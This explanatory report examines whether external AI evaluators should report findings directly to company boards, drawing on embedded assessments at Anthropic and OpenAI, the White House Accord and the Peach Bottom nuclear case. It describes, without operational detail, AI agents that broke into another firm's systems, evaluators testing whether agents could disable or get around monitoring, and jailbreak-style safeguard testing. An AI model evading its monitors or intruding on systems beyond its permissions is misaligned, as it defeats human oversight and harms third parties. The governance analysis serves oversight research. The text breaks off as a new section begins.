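# Whether external AI evaluators should report directly to company boards

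## What does reporting directly to a board mean?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They let outside organisations test those models and, more recently, examine how the companies themselves guard against harm. These organisations are called external evaluators, and the conclusions they report, such as that a model has a dangerous capability or that a safeguard does not work, are called findings. Evaluators can report findings to management, meaning the chief executive and the executives and staff who run the company day to day, or to the board of directors, who appoint and oversee management and owe legal duties to the company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that board oversight is also among the subjects of the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment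 that six US technology companies signed in September 2026. "Reporting to the board" can mean at least five different arrangements, which a company can combine.

### What external evaluators do

Most of the work external evaluators have done so far is testing models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of the practice by the industry's own association, a developer wants to know whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and, if it does, whether the safeguards work well enough to go ahead. To assess capability, external evaluators run tasks of their own design or re-run the developer's tests to check the results. To assess safeguards, they try to get past them as a malicious user might, for example by rephrasing requests or wearing down the model's refusals over long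 conversations. Some evaluators run no tests and instead review the developer's test designs and its argument for safety. They might ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only a decent grounding in microbiology.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's use of both testers and reviewers. Outside groups ran their own tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, deception and offensive hacking. OpenAI itself retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few others have the infrastructure for that, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the experiment. It changed the procedure after hearing from them.

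Reviews of how a company behaves are rarer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that current assessments mostly cover models and their capabilities, and that whole-company reviews of security and governance are still to come. The main exception is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they can test live systems, question staff and read incident reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one person from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had behaved when they broke into the systems of another firm,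 Hugging Face.

Who evaluators report to matters more in this newer kind of work. Unlike a capability test, which measures a model, an embedded assessment can reflect badly on a manager. Someone senior will usually have built, approved or vouched for a safeguard that turns out to be flawed, and that person may well be among the first to hear about the flaw.

An auditor checks something against stated criteria, as an accounting firm checks a financial statement against an accounting standard. Nobody has yet agreed on criteria for much of what external evaluators examine, so their work is not quite auditing. Schuett (2024) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that METR does not think of itself as an auditor, but he counts it as one for his own purposes.

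### Why directors depend on others

A board sets the company's strategic priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives. It delegates some of this work to board committees, which are groups of directors with a defined task such as overseeing audits or safety. OpenAI, for example, has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has an unusual body separate from the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the board's members.

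Non-executive directors serve part-time and do not watch the company work. Schuett points out that they rely on what executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the board would like to hear. He treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the people with legal responsibility for overseeing risk know less about it than the people they oversee. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly feeling that he had withheld important information from them, though Schuett warns that such accounts should be treated with caution.

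Filtering is the loss, softening or delay of a finding as management passes it upward. It can happen without anyone lying. For example, an engineer might write that a monitor cannot detect a certain class of activity. The head of the team then reports a coverage gap with a fix under way, and at the quarterly meeting the board sees a status report with one amber square on a page of green ones.

Large companies have a standard remedy called internal audit, a team independent of senior management that examines whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work. It reports to the board, usually through the board's audit committee. Schuett explains that the head of internal audit tells the board how far to believe what the chief risk officer reports about the size of the risks. Judging by public information, frontier AI companies did not seem to have such a team when he wrote.

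Internal audit and external evaluation can examine the same things, but internal auditors are normally employees, while an external evaluator is a separate organisation working under contract. Internal auditors have a charter, a work plan that the board approves, wide access to internal information, and a reporting line to the board that exists whether or not they have found anything. An external evaluator has only the access the company agreed to, and does not automatically have a reporting line to the board.

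The boundary is a little blurred because a company can also hire outsiders to do its internal audit, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains. Monzo, a British bank, had a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. Outsiders in that role are still doing internal audit, because they fill a standing function that answers to the board. When an in-house team does the work, people outside the company may distrust it because the company is assessing itself. An external evaluator avoids some of that suspicion but has no standing line to the board, and direct reporting would provide one.

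### Five things the phrase can mean

Direct reporting means that the evaluator delivers its own findings to the board or a board committee, without management's edits or permission. People who say that evaluators should "report to the board" may mean exactly this, something more, or much less.

Reporting directly to a board can mean that the board or one of its committees chooses the evaluator, sets the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. US law requires listed companies to deal with their financial auditors this way. The company still pays, but the evaluator has to worry about displeasing the board rather than management. At present, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that it never makes payment contingent on results. That rules out a fee for a favourable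 answer, but evaluators may still want to be hired again, and Charnock and colleagues name dependence on future work as a reason why an evaluator might soften a finding.

Directors may get the evaluator's full report or a summary, which management may have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy, since rewritten, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (a senior employee responsible for safety) would decide to deploy a model. Before going ahead, they would share the decision with the board and the Trust, along with the underlying capability report and any external feedback. This would give the board a lot of material, but management would still deliver it.

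The same policy shows why timing is a separate matter, because the board would hear only after two executives had decided. An evaluator can instead send its report to the directors before management sees it, or to both on the same day. It is harder for directors to overturn a decision management has already made than to make it themselves after getting the finding early.

A private session is a meeting between directors and an evaluator with no member of management present. The evaluator can use it to raise things they would hesitate to write down, for example that staff were slow to hand over logs or that the explanation for a failure kept changing. A board could hold such a session without reading the evaluator's report.

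The last feature is who controls the text. Management can fairly ask to correct errors, since outsiders do misread unfamiliar systems. Charnock and colleagues would give the company a limited time to point out factual mistakes and a narrow right to redact sensitive material, but not to remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would keep control of the report and state whether any redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI's contracts are stricter and require an evaluator to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says this review is for confidentiality and accuracy. Both arrangements concern publication. The case for redacting a copy that goes only to the board is much weaker, since directors must keep the company's secrets anyway.

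A company can adopt any one of these features without the others. For example, a board might hire the evaluator but read only management's two-page summary, or management might hire the evaluator but let the full report go to the directors. Direct reporting in the strict sense requires only that the evaluator's conclusions reach the directors unaltered and that management has no power to block their delivery. Board appointment, early delivery and private sessions strengthen the arrangement but are not essential to it.

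### Four routes for one finding

In a hypothetical case, a company runs thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. It has a monitoring system that should flag anything dangerous they do, and the directors believe that the system covers all of them. An external evaluator spends a month inside the company and finds that the system does not monitor about a tenth of the agents' activity. (The real assessment at Anthropic also found weaknesses in monitoring.) The evaluator finishes its report on day 1.

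Suppose first that the finding goes to management only. The head of monitoring and perhaps the chief executive know about it on day 1, but by the next quarterly meeting the directors know only what management has chosen to tell them, and they may still believe that coverage is complete. Once its access ends, the evaluator cannot see whether anyone closed the gap. Management may still close it, since it has the power to do so. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal escalation process, yet the company fixed one monitoring bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. The trouble starts when a fix is expensive, for example if it would mean shutting down the agents for two weeks. Naming a senior safety employee to receive findings helps somewhat, but that person is still part of management and may lack the authority or the inclination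 to press for such a fix.

Escalation means passing a serious or unresolved finding to a higher authority after management has had it first. Suppose the evaluator's contract gives management 30 days from the day it learns of a gap. If management closes the gap on day 20, the directors may never hear of it. If it does not, the evaluator goes to the board on day 31, and the directors learn both that a tenth of the activity went unwatched and that management has known for a month. A grave enough finding could go to the board immediately. Someone has to judge what counts as grave or unresolved, though, and Charnock and colleagues, who recommend escalation to the board, leave those criteria open. They also point out that evaluators who are not there continuously may not know whether management acted until their next visit. The right to escalate has to belong to the evaluator, because if management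 decides which findings reach the board, the arrangement is in effect the same as reporting only to management.

On the joint route, the board and management receive the same report on day 1. In practice management would probably see a draft some days earlier to check the facts, which does little harm so long as it cannot delay the report. The directors learn about the missing tenth before anyone has a fix or a settled explanation. They can set a date for management's answer and compare it with the original finding. They will also hear about problems that management would have cleared up by the end of the week. This route is direct reporting from the start, whereas escalation becomes direct reporting only on day 31, if it happens at all.

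The evaluator can also bypass the company and take the finding to a government body or the public. Charnock and colleagues envisage reports to government in exceptional cases, such as possible breaches of the law or imminent threats to safety, and these reports would be written for the purpose and largely unredacted. Officials would know nearly everything about the gap, but the directors might know nothing unless somebody told them. Publication would inform everybody on the same day, though a careful evaluator would leave out details that could help an attacker use the gap. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least quarterly, so readers might wait three months to learn about the gap, and an unbriefed director could find out from a newspaper. They also concede that companies may be less willing to host evaluators who can go to the government, which matters while hosting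 them is voluntary.

Companies can combine these routes. Charnock and colleagues favour a sequence in which the evaluator reports first to a senior safety employee, takes serious or unresolved issues to the board or a similar body, and goes to a government body if those steps fail. It would also include public reports alongside these steps. The evaluator would reach the directors, but generally only after management has had a chance to respond.

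## Who receives evaluators' findings now?

Evaluators have so far given their fullest findings to the company that granted them access. Three embedded assessments took place in 2026, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. In one of them, the evaluators said their readers were researchers and security staff. Since then, six companies have agreed that a board committee should also receive outside reports, and researchers have proposed ways to get serious findings to directors.

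### Three assessments inside companies

David Rein carried out METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, with the company's staff available to answer questions and comment on the work. METR (2026) reports that he found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had patched some of them by the time METR announced the exercise, and none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on whether its Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work.

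Rein wrote a 26-page report, which METR shared with Anthropic. Some METR staff got a redacted version. Anthropic, the company under assessment, therefore saw more of the findings than Rein's colleagues did, which limited how far they could check his conclusions. Companies do have a reason to limit what evaluators' staff see. METR's *Updates* lists an August 2026 notice of two security incidents at METR. Attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

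METR's announcement identifies the recipient only as "Anthropic", which could mean the monitoring team, the chief executive or the board.

OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one person from METR and one from Redwood Research read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, studied how it had set up its monitors, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and find out whether an agent could in principle disable or get around the monitoring. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI researchers and security staff.

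These readers can get a fault fixed quickly, but they are less well placed to decide whether OpenAI should have relied on the system in the first place, or whether it should run fewer agents until the repairs are done, especially if some of them built the system.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI later told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this, so they were relying on management's word, much as a director would. The two researchers had also worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. The precaution is reasonable, since AI companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, but an evaluator who wanted to show a director the underlying evidence would probably have needed the company's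 help.

The report also began to go out of date almost at once. The researchers examined the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Directors who first heard the findings at an autumn meeting would have learned about a system that had already changed.

OpenAI brought in the Hugging Face investigators while this exercise was still under way, to help explain something that had already gone wrong. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, had planned to spend two days at the company (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back in early August to clear these up. Their second report noted that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller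 set of transcripts. In this case management heard about the gaps and filled them, and it knew that the investigators were going to publish.

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover, and its own inquiry and repair plans were out of scope. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. A director could therefore learn much from the investigators' work about what the agents had done, but very little about how well management had responded. OpenAI also wrote its own report, drawing partly on theirs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published or check its claims.

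### What the company can cut

The public version of an evaluator's report can contain much less than the private one. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI allowed thirty raw excerpts into the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators could state whether OpenAI had cut anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, except where noted in the text.

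OpenAI got more restrictive terms for the review of its monitoring. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, and The Straits Times reports that they could not independently disclose what the company had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether something important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The pressure on the Hugging Face investigators came from wanting access again, not from fees. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used free model access worth roughly $400,000, and it had other funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in after future incidents. This affected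 some of their judgement calls over drafting and redaction. They also adjusted emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stand by their conclusions. Their account suggests that changing how evaluators are paid would leave part of the problem in place.

Directors can read whatever evaluators publish. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models between October 2025 and November 2026, along with summaries of tests it ran before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. But Charnock and colleagues note that the published report lacks some supporting context and that METR did not mark each omission.

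Publication can also be slow. The details of Rein's March findings appeared in that May report, and the public summary of the OpenAI monitoring review came out ten weeks after the exercise ended. By then METR's president, Chris Painter, had already given the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident, so at least senators have METR's account directly.

### What the companies have promised

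Under the White House Accord, a board committee would regularly receive evaluators' reports. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino's summary of the two-page text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should both check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and should make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

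This comes close to direct reporting. The committee would get the evaluator's report as well as management's account of it, and would be responsible for following up on repairs. But management could still spend two months negotiating the report's wording with the evaluator before giving it to the committee with a reassuring memo. Mascellino's summary doesn't cover who hires the evaluator, how soon the committee must see the report or whether management may edit it first. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they may settle some of these questions later.

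Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the signatories also did not define who is qualified to do the outside assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably suit its business, but the concern is sound. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope with it and get a favourable report. Even if the board committee received the full report without interference from management, it could be worse informed than before, because an outside firm would have signed off on an incomplete assessment.

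Desai also doubts that one kind of expert can do the whole job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals are used to examining governance and internal controls. A committee that hears from only one group may not notice what that group left out.

Not every company has an obvious body to receive evaluators' findings. OpenAI could use its existing Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fits less well, because the signatories agreed to a committee of directors and the Trust is separate from the board. No one outside the companies can enforce the arrangement. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, though the signatories accept that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

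In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team on a continuing basis. Charnock and colleagues report that the team would have desks in the company's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of the internal staff who assess risk. Anthropic could redact findings that were security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not just because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have signalled general support for the idea.

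Amodei's exceptions will be hard to apply to some of the most important findings. A description of an unrepaired hole in a monitoring system is unfavourable and security-sensitive, and an honest company would have good reason not to publish it. Everyone outside the company would then depend on someone inside who knew about the hole and had the power to act. It therefore matters more who receives findings privately, but Charnock and colleagues describe the two promises only in terms of access and publication.

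Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators on a permanent team may grow too close to the company, and they suggest that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company periodically review the findings. Those coworkers would need to see the findings in full, which their counterparts at METR could not do in March.

### What researchers have proposed

Charnock and colleagues favour taking findings first to a senior safety employee and then to the board. They also consider having no formal procedure, and see two advantages: a company can use its normal decision-making, and it may be more willing to volunteer. But they object that this gives little assurance that a significant finding will reach anyone senior, or that anyone will act on it.

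Under their own proposal, the senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. This should make findings that are critical of a team's work less likely to stay within that team. They add that also reporting the findings to the board helps only if the board is sufficiently independent and has the authority to make the company act.

Charnock and colleagues mention that a company could share findings with all its staff or only with designated people, but they do not examine the choice in detail. Wide circulation might achieve some of what direct reporting would, because management would find it hard to give directors a rosier version of a report that hundreds of employees had read. It would also make leaks more likely. A detailed account of how to evade the monitors would be risky to share with everyone, especially if the agents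 themselves can read internal documents.

Their proposals on publication would help directors indirectly. The evaluators' quarterly public reports would list the recommendations that the company had not yet addressed. The company would publish a response, stating which recommendations it would adopt, by when, and why it was declining the others. A director could compare the two documents and ask about the differences. METR set a small precedent in October 2025, when it published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments and how OpenAI followed them up.

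The comparison would miss anything the company had redacted, and summaries can mislead even without redactions. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that revealed an important weakness, which someone may press the evaluator to leave out of a summary because it caused no harm. The same argument could easily arise over a two-page summary for the board. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. They acknowledge that it might persuade more companies to take part, but they want guarantees that companies cannot block publication. If a company used the clause, only the people who received the findings privately could read them.

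The contract may also affect whether evaluators are legally protected when they report to directors. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting evaluators from legal liability for testing within the agreed scope and for reporting findings "through the agreed process". If that process ends with a senior employee, an evaluator who writes to a director may be stepping outside it and losing the protection. Charnock and colleagues also suggest protecting individual evaluators from retaliation by the company or their own employer if they take reasonable concerns about serious risks or wrongdoing to the relevant authorities. That would cover a letter to a regulator, but it is less clear whether it would cover a letter to the chair of the board. A company that wants evaluators to approach its directors should therefore name the directors in the contract.

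Reporting to management first is also poorly suited to some of what evaluators learn from interviews. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff may reveal concerns they have not raised with management. An evaluator who passed such a concern to a senior executive would be taking it to the people the employee had avoided, and might reveal who raised it. Charnock and colleagues also cite Homewood and colleagues (2025), who found psychological, organisational and legal reasons why employees withhold or alter what they tell reviewers. Employees may well say less if they expect their remarks to reach management.

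The problem would grow if evaluators took on the whole-company reviews that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes. Examining a company's governance means examining its management, which makes management an awkward first recipient of the results. Charnock and colleagues also list governance as a possible subject for later embedded assessments, in which evaluators would watch how the company makes, escalates and records its decisions.

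A company might show evaluators its board minutes, among other records, although it may hesitate because documents it shares can become subject to compelled disclosure. With the minutes, an evaluator could check whether last quarter's finding had reached the directors, and in what form.

Even if the board receives every report unedited, management can also shape what directors learn by choosing when to invite an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable results. Evaluators could agree in advance on events that should prompt a review, such as the failure of a safety control, but many of these events are visible only from inside, so evaluators would depend on the company to tell them. This is partly why Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence.

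Schuett's proposal for internal audit would give directors their own permanent source of information. It uses the three lines model, a common way of dividing up risk management in large companies. The managers who run an activity handle its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both. Internal auditors stay after an outside evaluator leaves, so they could check whether the company had made a repair and tell the directors if it had not. They could not replace the evaluator, since they may lack the skill to attack a monitoring system. But the two would work well together, and under the White House Accord the board committee would hear from both.

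The arrangements differ both in who receives the findings and in what the company can remove from them.

| Arrangement | Who receives the findings | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's exercise at Anthropic | Anthropic; some METR staff, in redacted form | METR published details in May without needing the company's approval |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring review at OpenAI | OpenAI researchers and security staff; the public, in a broad summary | Sensitive information in the public summary, without the evaluators being free to disclose the cuts |
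| The Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI; the public, in a shorter version | Any non-public information in the public version, beyond the agreed scope and terms |
| White House Accord, as Mascellino summarises it | An independent committee of the board | No rule given |
| Amodei's promise | The public; private readers not specified | Sensitive, privileged or confidential material, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
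| Charnock and colleagues | A named senior employee; the board if the concern is serious or unresolved; government in exceptional cases; the public every quarter | Sensitive information in the public report, under a narrow right |
| Schuett's internal audit | The board, from the company's own auditors | Not applicable, since the auditors report to the board independently of senior management |

### What the law requires

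The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, one of several legal texts that now deal with outside evaluation, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign it must ensure that adequately qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. This provision covers who does the testing, so a company can comply fully and still send the results to the head of the team that built the model.

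An Illinois bill, SB 315, goes further. It would require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the bill. This is auditing in the proper sense, because the bill supplies the criteria. The companies would also have to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. The framework would be a natural place to state who receives an evaluator's findings. If a company named its board there, its auditors, its employees and the press could hold it to that commitment.

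California's SB 53 law sets a default quarterly schedule for companies to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues chose the same interval for their public reports. Many boards also meet about four times a year, so a company could give its directors the evaluator's latest report alongside its own assessment for the state. The directors could then see where the two disagreed before the company filed its assessment.

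## What would a direct line to the board change?

The usual argument for direct reporting is that findings sound less serious by the time they reach the board. Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical case tells the head of monitoring that a tenth of the agents' activity isn't monitored. The head of monitoring tells the senior safety executive, who tells the chief executive, who tells the board. Assume, purely for illustration, that each of the three has an 80% chance of passing on a serious finding intact, meaning that the listener can still tell how serious it is. The chance that the finding reaches the board intact is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The board would fail to learn how serious almost half of such findings are, even though each person passes on most of them intact.

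The 0.8 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.9 per person the result rises to 73%, and at 0.7 it falls to 34%. Removing one person from the chain and keeping the others at 0.8 gives 64%.

The calculation also assumes that each person's lapses are independent of the others'. In a real company, people at every layer may well soften the same findings, because everyone knows what the chief executive dislikes hearing. If all three people soften exactly the same fifth of findings, 80% reach the board intact instead of 51%, but the fifth that doesn't is probably the most embarrassing part. Reporting those findings again doesn't help, whereas with independent lapses, an evaluator who reported the same problem on three separate visits would have an 88% chance of getting it to the board intact at least once.

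An average of 0.8 can also hide a large difference between welcome and unwelcome findings. If half of all findings are welcome and each person passes them on with probability 0.95, while the other half are unwelcome and each person passes them on with probability 0.65, the average is still 0.8. But about 86% of the welcome findings reach the board intact, compared with only 27% of the unwelcome ones.

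The sum also favours the evaluator by assuming that every change does damage, but a manager who notices that the evaluator misread a log and withdraws the finding improves what the board hears.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, evaluated the plant repeatedly. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a January 1988 letter. The utility's president (Austin, 1988) forwarded the letter to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

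In December 1984 INPO's evaluators told the chief executive and chief operating officer in person that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they put the plant in their lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive, Lee Everett, that standards there were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after management reacted defensively. He met both executives privately in April 1986. That June the NRC fined the company $200,000 over operators' errors, and the NRC's most senior official also wrote to Everett. INPO evaluated the plant again in October and gave it a slightly better grade. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

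Throughout this period, the recipients Pate named were executives. He first briefed a committee of directors on 28 August 1987, at the committee's request. That was five months after the shutdown and two years and eight months after the evaluation that begins his chronology.

Everett, however, was both chairman of the board and chief executive, as his open letter to employees in the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* shows. The most powerful director had therefore known from the start. Pate did not write what Everett had told the other directors. When the chief executive also chairs the board, an evaluator who writes to the chair is writing to management. Pate addressed his 1988 letter to Robert Harrison, who chaired the directors' special committee on nuclear oversight, and enclosed copies for every member of the board, though Everett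 got his separately.

Pate's letter contains good evidence of filtering. He concluded that staff often did not report problems to their managers, and that managers often dealt badly with the ones they did hear about. He blamed a climate that the most senior managers had set, which is how layers of management come to fail together. The company had placed six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, to no effect, and eventually went to the NRC.

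Senior executives could also reverse the meaning of a message. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultancy had reviewed the company in depth and found that the problems were confined to the plant and did not originate in head office. The next day the consultancy's president told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the two senior executives weeks earlier. Pate added that he was not accusing either man of dishonesty, but saw an inability or refusal to face problems in the company's own nuclear organisation. Directors who relied on the executives' account of the review would have been badly misled, whether or not anyone had lied to them.

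The company's leadership changed soon after the letter. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management and described a search for an outsider to lead the nuclear side of the business. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), he resigned on 3 February, after the INPO report became public. Letters from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) show that a former admiral had joined the board by August and that the company had a new chief executive by September. For its record, the company also paid a $1.25 million penalty that the NRC (1988) described as the largest ever for a utility licensee.

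It is hard to say how much of this was due to the board letter. The regulator had already closed the plant, and in September it had rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the site. Pate also asked Everett to give the letter to the company's insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior management. Members of the directors' committee had heard much of the same history in August. Over the following months, the company announced a reorganisation that Pate thought would solve little, since the same managers held the main jobs. The private briefing seems to have produced much less than a written report that the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator would also read. Peach Bottom is therefore stronger evidence that management can hold back or reshape warnings for years than that telling the directors is enough. It also cannot show what the directors would have done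 with a letter in 1985.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

The dispute over OpenAI's board concerns how much directors could learn from their chief executive, Sam Altman, and did not involve an outside evaluator. Helen Toner was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. In an interview the following May, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not know how well those processes were working or what might need to change. She also said that they had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each individual episode.

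Bret Taylor, chair of the new board, replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to the subject. He did not answer her specific claims, but pointed out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. He also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal.

WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. It found that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. It concluded that they had the right to do so, but that they acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not make dismissal necessary. It also found that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board (Fortune, 2024),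 gave its reasons accurately.

Toner and WilmerHale contradict each other less than the exchange suggests. WilmerHale explained why the directors acted, while Toner described whether they could rely on what they were told. A board can lose trust in its chief executive partly because he misdescribes a safety process, even if it has no particular worry about product safety. The published summary does not settle whether this chief executive did so. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, complained in 2024 that employees, the press and the public had not seen the full report.

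More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her testimony concerns what Altman told a colleague, so it supports Toner's account only indirectly. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims about the company's shift toward profit,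 so the verdict neither supports nor weakens Toner's account.

Directors did eventually hear from people other than Altman, but it took a long time. According to RTÉ, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for them. Toner said that two executives came forward in October 2023 with experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before. An outside evaluator with regular meetings with the board would not have had to overcome that reluctance.

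The evaluator's job determines whether it would have known anything useful. Someone hired to test a model for dangerous capabilities would not have known whether the next model had gone to the internal safety board, but someone examining how the company decides on releases could easily have told the directors. If Toner's account is right, her board needed information about the company's procedures, which outsiders have only recently begun to examine.

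### What companies do with published findings

Two famous cases cannot show how often companies fail to act on an outside evaluator's finding. The largest count so far is in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). The paper draws 1,120 separate findings from 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classes 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

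Of those, 179 met the paper's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the paper found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding.

A company can fail this test while behaving well. If an engineer reads a published jailbreak and patches it the next day, the fix still counts as a failure to respond unless the company announces it and credits the finder. Companies have some reason not to announce fixes, since an announcement can point attackers to other users' unpatched systems or lead lawyers to ask why nobody fixed the fault sooner. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies failed to respond to these findings, and the true figure could be much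 lower.

Every finding in the study was public, so directors could have read them all without a direct line to the evaluators, and management could not have kept them secret from the board. If companies did ignore many of these findings, the problem would have been that no director had to read them and nobody had to answer to the board about them. A report addressed to a committee, with an item on its agenda and a deadline for management's reply, might fix that, but just sending directors the text would not.

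Directors who relied on public documents might also be reading a redacted text. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that, under some arrangements, the public document is a summary the company wrote.

### Why management might reasonably go first

Management has a good case for seeing findings before the board does, and it does not depend on wanting to hide anything.

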